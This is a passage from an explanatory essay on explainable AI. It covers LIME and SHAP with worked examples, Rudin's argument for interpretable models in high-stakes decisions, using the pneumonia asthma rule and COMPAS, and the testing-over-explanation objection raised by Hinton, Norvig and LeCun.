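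The scheme promises to combine the strengths of both traditions, but it uses "explain" in two senses. A third-wave system would have a model that explains the world, for example why a giraffe's long neck helps it feed. Most methods in the XAI program explain an output, for example which part of a photograph raised the score for "giraffe". A system can do either without the other. The description of the second wave is also out of date. Large language models come from statistical learning on big data, and by 2026 they reason and use context far better than the second-wave systems described in the slides.

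### LIME, step by step

The method the call cites for model induction is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had introduced earlier that year in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME imitates a model only in the neighbourhood of one case, whereas TREPAN is designed to imitate a network everywhere. A short explanation cannot describe everything a complicated model does, but it may describe fairly well what the model does with one photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

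LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then creates variants of the case by removing parts at random, which for a photograph means turning patches grey, and records the model's score for each variant. Finally, it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the parts still present. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a case *x* as

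ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the model, *G* is a family of simple models, and *g* is a candidate from that family. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the scores of *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the *g* for which the sum of the two is smallest, so an explanation has to be both close to the model and short. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, *g* gives each part a weight and adds up the weights of the parts present. Ω is zero if *g* uses no more than *K* parts and infinite if it uses more, which simply limits the explanation to *K* parts. The error is

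*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

For each variant *z*, LIME squares the difference between the model's score and the simple formula's prediction from *z*′, the list of parts still present. It multiplies this square by the weight πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the original *x*, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME then adds up these weighted squares over all the variants, so errors on variants close to the original count for more.

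Suppose that a network gives a photograph a score of 0.96 for "giraffe", and divide the photograph into just three patches: the neck, the body and the trees behind. (The numbers are invented, and LIME would normally use many more patches.) If σ is set so that the weight halves with each patch turned grey, the calculation looks like this:

| Patches visible | Weight πₓ | Network's score | LIME's prediction |
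|---|---|---|---|
| neck, body, trees | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| neck, trees | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| neck, body | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| body, trees | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| neck | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| trees | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| body | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| none | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error is smallest when the neck has a weight of 0.50, the trees 0.36 and the body 0.10. The predictions in the last column are sums of these weights. The predictions are within 0.04 of the network's scores when at most one patch is missing, and off by as much as 0.14 when two patches are missing. If *K* is 2, LIME drops the body and fits the formula again, which gives 0.54 for the neck and 0.40 for the trees. The user sees those two patches highlighted and learns that the network relies heavily on the background. An accuracy test would not reveal this if most giraffes in the test photographs also stood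 in front of trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a widely used test collection of internet newsgroup messages. A classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose between the two by their accuracy on the original test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

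Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no set of patches can express the reason. If the model's behaviour is complicated even near the case being explained, no simple sum will match it, although LIME can calculate how good the match is and show the user. Like TREPAN's invented patients, photographs with grey patches may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation, and later tests found that such methods can mislead.

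### The husky-and-wolf experiment

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

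They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow in the photograph of the misclassified husky.

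Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The second result is more impressive, because most students already distrusted the classifier after seeing its two mistakes, but fewer than half had spotted the cause.

The experiment shows that LIME can help trained people find a flaw that image patches can reveal. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the extra time or from the hint that something was worth explaining. Because the students never saw a good classifier, the experiment also can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or simply make them more suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people without training in machine learning to choose between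 the two newsgroup classifiers, and they mostly picked the better one from its explanations.

### Shapley values and saliency maps

The weights that LIME produces depend on settings such as σ, for which there is no obviously right value. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes its weights from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The parts of the photograph are the members, and the network's score is the winnings. The share of part *i* is

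φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of parts, *v*(*S*) is the score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible, and the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the amount by which the score rises when part *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of adding the parts in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

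The three parts of the giraffe photograph can be added in six orders. The trees add 0.22 to the score when they come first, which happens in two of the six. They add 0.48 after the neck alone and 0.45 after the body alone, each of which happens once, and 0.36 when they come last, which happens twice. The average over the six orders is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the neck and 0.11 for the body. The three shares add up to 0.96, which is the difference between the score for the whole photograph and the score for a blank one. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

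In this example SHAP and LIME nearly agree, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the weights πₓ follow a particular formula. Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical, because 20 parts have more than a million combinations. The software therefore usually works from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. The Shapley formula also doesn't specify what a missing part should look like. Replacing the trees with grey, a blur or a piece of another photograph can give different scores, and so different explanations.

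Saliency maps are a more direct method for neural networks. Backpropagation, which is used to train these networks, can also calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for "giraffe". The simplest saliency map shows the size of this effect as the pixel's brightness. A widely used variant, Grad-CAM, makes a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map of the regions that favoured the answer. Schwalbe and Finzel count Grad-CAM and LIME among the most prominent methods in computer vision, and the Raytheon BBN team used Grad-CAM in the DARPA program.

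A saliency map is quicker to compute than a LIME explanation, which in 2016 took about ten minutes for one photograph, but it requires access to the inside of the network. If the map highlights the neck, the score depends on those pixels, but the user has to guess whether the network responded to the length of the neck, the pattern of the coat or the edge against the sky. MYCIN's printed rules gave the finding and what followed from it, whereas LIME, SHAP and saliency maps only identify where the important evidence was.

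### What the program reported in 2021

Matt Turek of DARPA presented the program's results in July 2021. According to his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the user studies had 12,700 participants. Of these, 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900. It is unlikely that most of the first group were the subject experts for whom DARPA had intended the explanations.

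The most favourable finding was that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that give only decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. The slides do not give the size of these effects or the number of studies that found no benefit. The preference for explanations is weak evidence that the program met its goal of helping people trust AI systems appropriately, since people may like an explanation that does not improve their judgement.

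Guided zoom, a method from Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as it had in training, and corrected the answer if necessary. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, and by about 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. These gains are small, but they are evidence against the idea that explanation must reduce accuracy. At Carnegie Mellon, people using an explanation tool were better than the automated systems of September 2020 at detecting classifiers in which an attacker had planted a hidden trigger.

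Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried explanation by example on chest images. Their system showed radiologists other images, chosen to teach them why it had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting the condition. This is a success by the explainable AI program's standard, because a doctor who can predict a system's mistakes knows when to ignore it. The result does not show that the radiologists' diagnoses improved.

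Another Berkeley project let people give a self-driving car advice as written rules, adding knowledge of the road that the learned model had missed. Turek reports that this improved users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Advice also gives users a way to correct an error, which was the subject of the last of Gunning's six questions. The 2016 evaluation plan had listed correction only as "extra credit". MYCIN's specialists could already correct its errors with TEIRESIAS.

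## The case for models that people can read

A model is much easier to correct if people can read it. DARPA's program funded readable models as one of three strategies, but some researchers want developers to use only these models for decisions that can damage a person's health or take away their freedom. They think developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

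The models Rudin recommends look a lot like symbolic AI. She traces rule lists and decision trees back to the hand-written expert systems of the 1970s, and point-scoring systems to a 1928 formula for predicting parole violations. Now, however, a learning program finds the rules in data. This avoids the slow work of getting knowledge out of specialists, but nobody has vouched for the rules. A learned rule may have only a correlation behind it, whereas the doctor who wrote a MYCIN rule had a medical reason for it, even though the program did not store that reason.

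### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Its main database covered 14,199 patients in 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

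*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one method, a rule learner. Bruce Buchanan had worked on MYCIN, and the new rules had the same if-then form. One rule classified patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Like MYCIN's rules, each had a certainty factor, but the program calculated it from the rule's record on the training patients instead of taking it from a doctor.

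Choosing the rules by accuracy alone gave a useless result. The most accurate set was right for 90% of the test patients, but it classified 99% as low-risk, and 422 of those patients died. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. When the program weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, it classified 1,521 patients (35%) as low-risk, and 15 of them died.

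The rule learner also found, unexpectedly, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals consider them high-risk and often put them straight into intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma.

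The pattern was dangerous because the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. Relying on a model that had learned this pattern could mean sending asthmatics home, away from the treatment that had kept their death rate low. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics there had received the same care and using the pattern would have made the model more accurate. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated in 1995 that, because all their data came from inpatients, any model built on the data assumed that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. As Caruana points out, the same pattern would be correct and useful for an insurer estimating deaths under existing care.

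The project had also trained a neural network, which Caruana describes as its most accurate model, but decided not to use it on patients. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received intensive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The project instead chose logistic regression, a formula that gives each finding one weight. This model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

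This story has become a standard argument for readable models, but parts of it are less solid than the retellings suggest. The 1995 paper does not print the asthma rule, which is known from Caruana's later accounts. He infers from the rule learner that the network had learned the same pattern, and does not report testing this. The network's advantage was also small on these patients. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had eight models each pick the patients most likely to survive. Whether the models picked 10% of the patients or 60%, the death rates in their groups differed by no more than one percentage point. The project therefore gave up little by dropping the network, a choice that would have been harder if the network had been saving many more lives.

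### Seeing and editing the pattern

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a generalized additive model (GAM), a type of formula that statisticians invented in the 1980s:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y*] is the probability that the patient dies, and *g* converts this probability *P* into log odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). The constant β₀ is the baseline risk, and each *x* is one finding, such as age or temperature. Each *f* is a curve that turns the value of that finding into risk points. In logistic regression, every curve must be a straight line. A GAM can learn that the risk from age is flat until 50 and rises steeply after 66. Since each curve depends on only one finding, a doctor can view it as a graph.

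A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to about −2.2 points. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, so a patient with no other contributions has a total of −1.85, or a 13.6% risk of death. If asthma contributed −0.4 (an invented figure), an 86-year-old with asthma would have a total of −2.25, or a 9.5% risk. A doctor who sees the asthma graph dip below zero can edit it without changing the other graphs. Setting it to zero brings the risk back to 13.6%, and redrawing it at +0.4 raises the risk to 19.0%.

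Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because the model could then learn part of the pattern from related findings, such as wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

Caruana and colleagues also allowed terms for pairs of findings, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which a doctor can read as a coloured map. The program chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The researchers of the 1990s had missed both patterns. Caruana explains that their program had learned no rule about chest pain, so they could not have found that pattern by reading the rules.

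The graphs show correlations, not causes. The jump in risk at age 67, for instance, might reflect retirement, a change of health insurance or chance. A doctor can see the error in the asthma graph, but needs medical knowledge from elsewhere to decide how high to redraw it, because the data include no asthmatics who were treated at home.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that come from a second model imitating the black box, as in TREPAN and LIME. If the imitation always agreed with the black box, she argues, nobody would need the black box, because the readable imitation could make the decisions. So as long as the black box is needed, its explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

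An imitation could match all of a model's outputs and still calculate them differently, a limit that also applies to TREPAN. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in US data. An imitation could match most of its predictions with a rule about race. The explanation "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" would then describe a calculation the model never made. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica approximated the score with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal record.

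An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same.

The first step of Rudin's argument works against an imitation meant to represent the whole model, but it is weaker against partial statements. For example, "You would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a black box, even though it could not replace the model. Rudin separately objects to this kind of explanation because several changes might have secured the loan, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

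Rudin's remaining arguments are practical. A judge often knows something that the score leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see that omission at once if the formula were public. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information per form. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, and Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

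### Three rules against COMPAS

As an alternative, Rudin offers a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

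A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, explain how it works. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one promising rule at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS calculates, for each unfinished list, the best score any continuation could reach. If it has already found a list with a better score, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no list built from the candidate rules scores better on the training data than the best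 one it found.

The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time, and COMPAS 66.0%, on people whose records were not used in training. COMPAS's secret formula and more than 130 factors therefore gave the courts no measurable gain in accuracy on this task. A defendant can also see that the rule list uses age and sex, and can argue that it should not.

The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read, is a better test. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS was as accurate as random forests on the same data. But every method was wrong about roughly one person in three, and when an outcome is this hard to predict, a complex model can detect little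 that a simple one would miss. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using their lists to make policy, because the lists predict outcomes but do not model cause and effect.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and cites DARPA's graph as an example of the belief. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have names such as "age" or "number of prior offences". To support it, she points out that many different models often fit a data set about equally well, and conjectures that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it.

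Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, also wants readable models in medicine, but he says that developers often do have to trade accuracy for intelligibility. His results help explain the disagreement. The table gives AUCs for two tasks. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

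| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Logistic regression does worst on both tasks, which supports Caruana's point about the simplest models. Rudin's point is supported too, because the GAM with pairs equals or beats the black boxes. However, the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to check as a whole, so Caruana and colleagues show the ones that matter most for each patient. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, these included the number of hospital stays in the past year, which was 19.

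Other evidence on structured data also mostly favors readable models. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's group submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes were no more accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1%, while readable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. In *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia*, Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont (2014) found that learned rules did better than several leading methods.

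Readable models sometimes predict less well. *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* (2022) reports that rules matched groups of decision trees at predicting readmission in general, but that XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, predicted readmission for pneumonia better. Most of these comparisons also come from people who develop readable methods and have an interest in tuning them well. The comparisons justify trying a readable model first, but they don't show that one will always be good enough.

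Rudin wants the law to require this attempt. Her stronger proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Images and language

Photographs are harder, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is far ahead here. She proposes a neural network with an added layer of prototypes, which are typical parts of training photographs. To identify a sparrow, the network compares the bird's head and throat with prototypical heads and throats, then adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the same networks without the added layer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the comparisons are part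 of the calculation. But the network still learns what counts as similar, so a user can see that two throats match but not whether colour or shape made them match.

Large language models, which dominate AI in 2026, are even further from Rudin's examples. They take in and produce free text, so there is no table of named findings to build a rule list from, and no GAM can write a letter or answer an open question. None of the comparisons above includes a large language model, so they give no reason to think that readable models could replace chatbots, and Rudin did not claim that they could.

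Her argument still applies when someone proposes using a language model for a decision that a court or hospital could make from a table of known facts. A language model's fluency is not evidence that it would predict rearrest better than three rules. A hospital could also use both kinds of model, with a language model extracting findings from a doctor's notes and a GAM calculating the risk. The doctor could then check each finding against the notes and follow the calculation, but would still have no explanation of how the language model interpreted the notes.

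## The deep learning objection: test the system, do not ask it to explain

Some deep learning researchers would use the language model without that missing explanation if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes with the notes than people do. A hospital relies on a good radiologist in much the same way, without knowing what goes on in her brain. These researchers think trust in a system should depend on its performance, and that requiring explanations adds little safety and can keep a useful system from people who need it.

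Hinton stated this position most bluntly in December 2018, when he told *Wired* that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) quotes the remark in a discussion of how to bring algorithms into forensic science. Hinton argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, and that they make up a story when asked to. He added that if simple rules could tell whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. He concluded that regulators should run experiments to see whether a system is biased and whether it kills fewer people than a human would. In February 2020 he asked on Twitter whether an AI surgeon that cures 90% of cancer patients but cannot explain how it works should be illegal, when the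 alternative is a human surgeon who cures 80%.

Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, had raised similar doubts in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017. According to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017), he argued that future computers shouldn't be expected to explain their thinking. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a milder view, that explanations are good to have but not enough.

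LeCun took the same side in a debate at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2017. The debate, listed as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), was about whether machine learning needs interpretability. LeCun argued that testing is what matters in the end, and Caruana answered with the pneumonia case.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes Hinton's demonstration for doctors. He writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a two. If people name some features, he can show them another handwritten two that has none of them. They recognise it anyway, so their list can't fully explain how they recognise twos. Hinton says that radiologists, like everyone else, routinely make such judgments without knowing exactly how.

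Norvig drew on cognitive psychology to argue that people make a decision first and produce an explanation only when asked, so the explanation may not be the true one. In *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, Peng (2017) was "genuinely amazed" by Norvig's remarks as a whole but found this part reasonable. Norvig expected AI to eventually work the same way, with one system trained to give the answer and a second trained to explain it. Computerworld mentions an image system of this kind whose developers acknowledged that its explanations did not have to match its reasoning.

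The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made a related argument in 2019. They suspected that people hold machines to a double standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Zerilli and colleagues still thought that an algorithm's decisions call for justification, but at the same level as human decisions, which people justify by citing beliefs and aims without describing their neurons.

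Swofford and Champod report a 2014 study in which people gave up on an algorithm sooner than on a person who had made the same mistake. People who had seen the algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

The best reply to this objection is that reasons are useful even when they don't accurately describe what happened in someone's head. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a black box, but points out that a patient can question a doctor about a decision, unlike an opaque algorithm. Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, add that doctors have to justify their recommendations to patients, and sometimes to colleagues and regulators. Others can then check the reasons against the facts. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project, wanted explanations from machines for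 this purpose, and told Axios, "I wanted to be able to critique it."

Giving a reason also commits a person to acting consistently with it. A loan officer who refuses an applicant for having too little collateral will face awkward questions if she lends to the next person with the same collateral. Norvig's second system would create no such commitment, because it describes the first system's decisions without influencing them. If the two systems are separate, a bank could change the lending model completely and still print the old reasons. So Norvig's comparison is a good argument against accepting a machine's stated reasons at face value, but it gives no reason to stop asking people for theirs.

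### Tests in place of explanations

Norvig's alternative was to examine many outputs together. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and tells him he had too little collateral. He can't tell from the explanation whether that was the real reason or the system reacted to his skin colour. An auditor with thousands of decisions can compare applicants who had the same collateral, income and debts. If the bank refused 10% of the white applicants and 30% of the black ones, the auditor has strong evidence of bias, which no reasoning trace from a single case could provide.

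LeCun compared AI systems to drugs. Researchers test a drug in stages, often starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many participants die. Doctors may prescribe a drug that passes, even if nobody knows how it works. The philosopher Alex John London developed this comparison in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

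Medicine adopted this attitude deliberately. Swofford and Champod recount that in 1992 the founders of evidence-based medicine told doctors to rely less on intuition and on reasoning from how disease affects the body, and more on research results. In psychology, Paul Meehl's 1954 review of twenty studies found that statistical methods consistently forecast better than experts. A later analysis of 136 studies found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. An expert's ability to give reasons is therefore a poor guide to whether her forecasts are right. However, Meehl's statistical methods included simple linear formulas that people can read, so this evidence for testing over expert intuition doesn't favour black boxes over Rudin's readable models.

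The main weakness of testing is that test data can have the same faults as training data. Quinn and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted how much medical care patients would need. Its designers had tried to keep race out of it, but they measured need by the past cost of a patient's care. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It would have appeared accurate in a test that compared its predictions with other patients' costs. A test against measures of illness could have exposed the error, but only if someone had first suspected that cost was the wrong measure.

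An explanation can raise that suspicion. LIME did so for the newsgroup classifier, whose test messages contained the same telltale headers as its training messages. Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) reports similar doubts about AI systems for cancer diagnosis. Earlier studies suggested that these systems could detect features in tissue images that a specialist can't see. Those studies had not used explanation methods, so a group at the institute thought the systems might have relied on a shortcut in the data, and began developing an explanation method to find out. Used this way, explanations complement testing by helping researchers choose which test to run next.

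In the NIPS debate, Caruana argued that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful. Caruana's claim is too strong, because a trial that sent home the asthmatics whom the pneumonia model rated low-risk would have revealed the model's error without any explanation. But the trial would have harmed patients. A program that plays board games can lose a million test games without harming anyone, so its developers can do without explanations much more easily than a hospital can.

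The comparison with drugs also depends on how strictly people test AI systems. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. That is why doctors can trust the result without knowing the mechanism. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on a pair of 2018 articles about deep learning for doctors, complained about "the belief that we need randomized trials for everything". He said that most medical AI consists of diagnostic tests and predictive scores, which need careful validation but not the same type of testing. Perhaps he is right, but without randomised trials of AI, the success of aspirin and lithium is much weaker support for trusting an unexplained network.

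Quinn and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that there were few sound studies of how reliable medical AI is, and that a tool can do well in the laboratory and fail in a clinic. They also quoted Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals "should stop training radiologists now". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton later admitted he had been too early by about a factor of three. A program can match specialists on a set of images long before it can take over their work.

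Some doctors who might use such systems are comfortable relying on tests. *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study on AI in intensive care with participants from 24 countries, quotes a physician who would accept an unexplained system if there were evidence that it worked. Another noted that anaesthetists already use monitors that turn brain waves into a single number by a patented, undisclosed method. But a skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw signal. A third physician expected everyone to be happy with a black box until it stopped working or people used it for something it wasn't meant for.

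Testing also can't establish what should count as success. Quinn and colleagues imagine a model that recommends the chemotherapy that gives patients the most time, even though a particular patient would prefer fewer months in better health. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* accepts that London's comparison seems to justify relying on an opaque but reliable system, but replies that patients want to make or share in their own decisions and need reasons they can assess. This need is especially clear when doctors propose to stop treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes over such decisions often arise because families do not know whether the doctors think treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. A more accurate forecast of death would not tell families which of these is the reason.

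### The AI surgeon

Hinton's surgeon example is persuasive because it is about a ban. If the figures are right, making the AI surgeon illegal would mean ten fewer cures per hundred patients. Some authors have gone further and suggested that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley (2025) suggests in *Data over dialogue* that the lethal prejudice may instead be preferring a highly accurate black box to a less accurate but more interpretable system, because this preference could reduce the benefits of AI to patients or even harm them.

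Everything depends on the two cure rates, which Hinton simply stipulates. In practice somebody has to measure them, and they can mislead even if every patient is counted correctly. In the following invented figures, the AI surgeon mostly operates on early cancers:

| | Early cancers cured | Late cancers cured | All cancers cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
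| Human surgeon | 480 of 500 (96%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The totals match Hinton's example, yet the human surgeon does better with both kinds of cancer. The AI surgeon has the higher overall rate only because it gets more of the easy cases. A randomised trial would correct the mistake of judging the surgeons by these overall rates, but an explanation of how the black-box AI operates wouldn't, so this objection supports Hinton's call for better testing. It also shows how much testing is needed before anyone faces the choice he describes. Even after a good trial, the rate may not hold in a hospital with different patients or equipment.

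Critics also question whether patients would have to choose between accuracy and explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023), Rudin rejects the idea that a powerful model has to be incomprehensible. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of named facts, and surgery depends on images and movement, so she may be right about bail decisions while Hinton is right about surgeons. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with drugs misguided. It concedes that explainable models sometimes perform less well, but recommends building tools that can explain themselves wherever that loss is acceptable, which it would decide case by case.

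Some researchers who share Hinton's worry about losing accuracy agree with Rudin about explanations added afterwards. Boris Babic and colleagues warned in 2021 that explainable AI could mislead its audience and weaken the predictive power that makes these programs useful. Babic says in Proto (2021) that an interpretable program might sometimes match or outperform a black box, but he finds post-hoc explanation "more worrisome".

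### Engineering before theory

At the same NIPS conference, LeCun also defended deep learning against a broader complaint. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting a test-of-time award, said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he argued that alchemists discovered useful things about metals, glass and medicines, but also believed they could turn other metals into gold. It took a scientific revolution to discard their theories. He said machine learning researchers likewise had methods that worked, but did not know why. He did not want systems that affect healthcare and elections to rely on methods that researchers did not understand.

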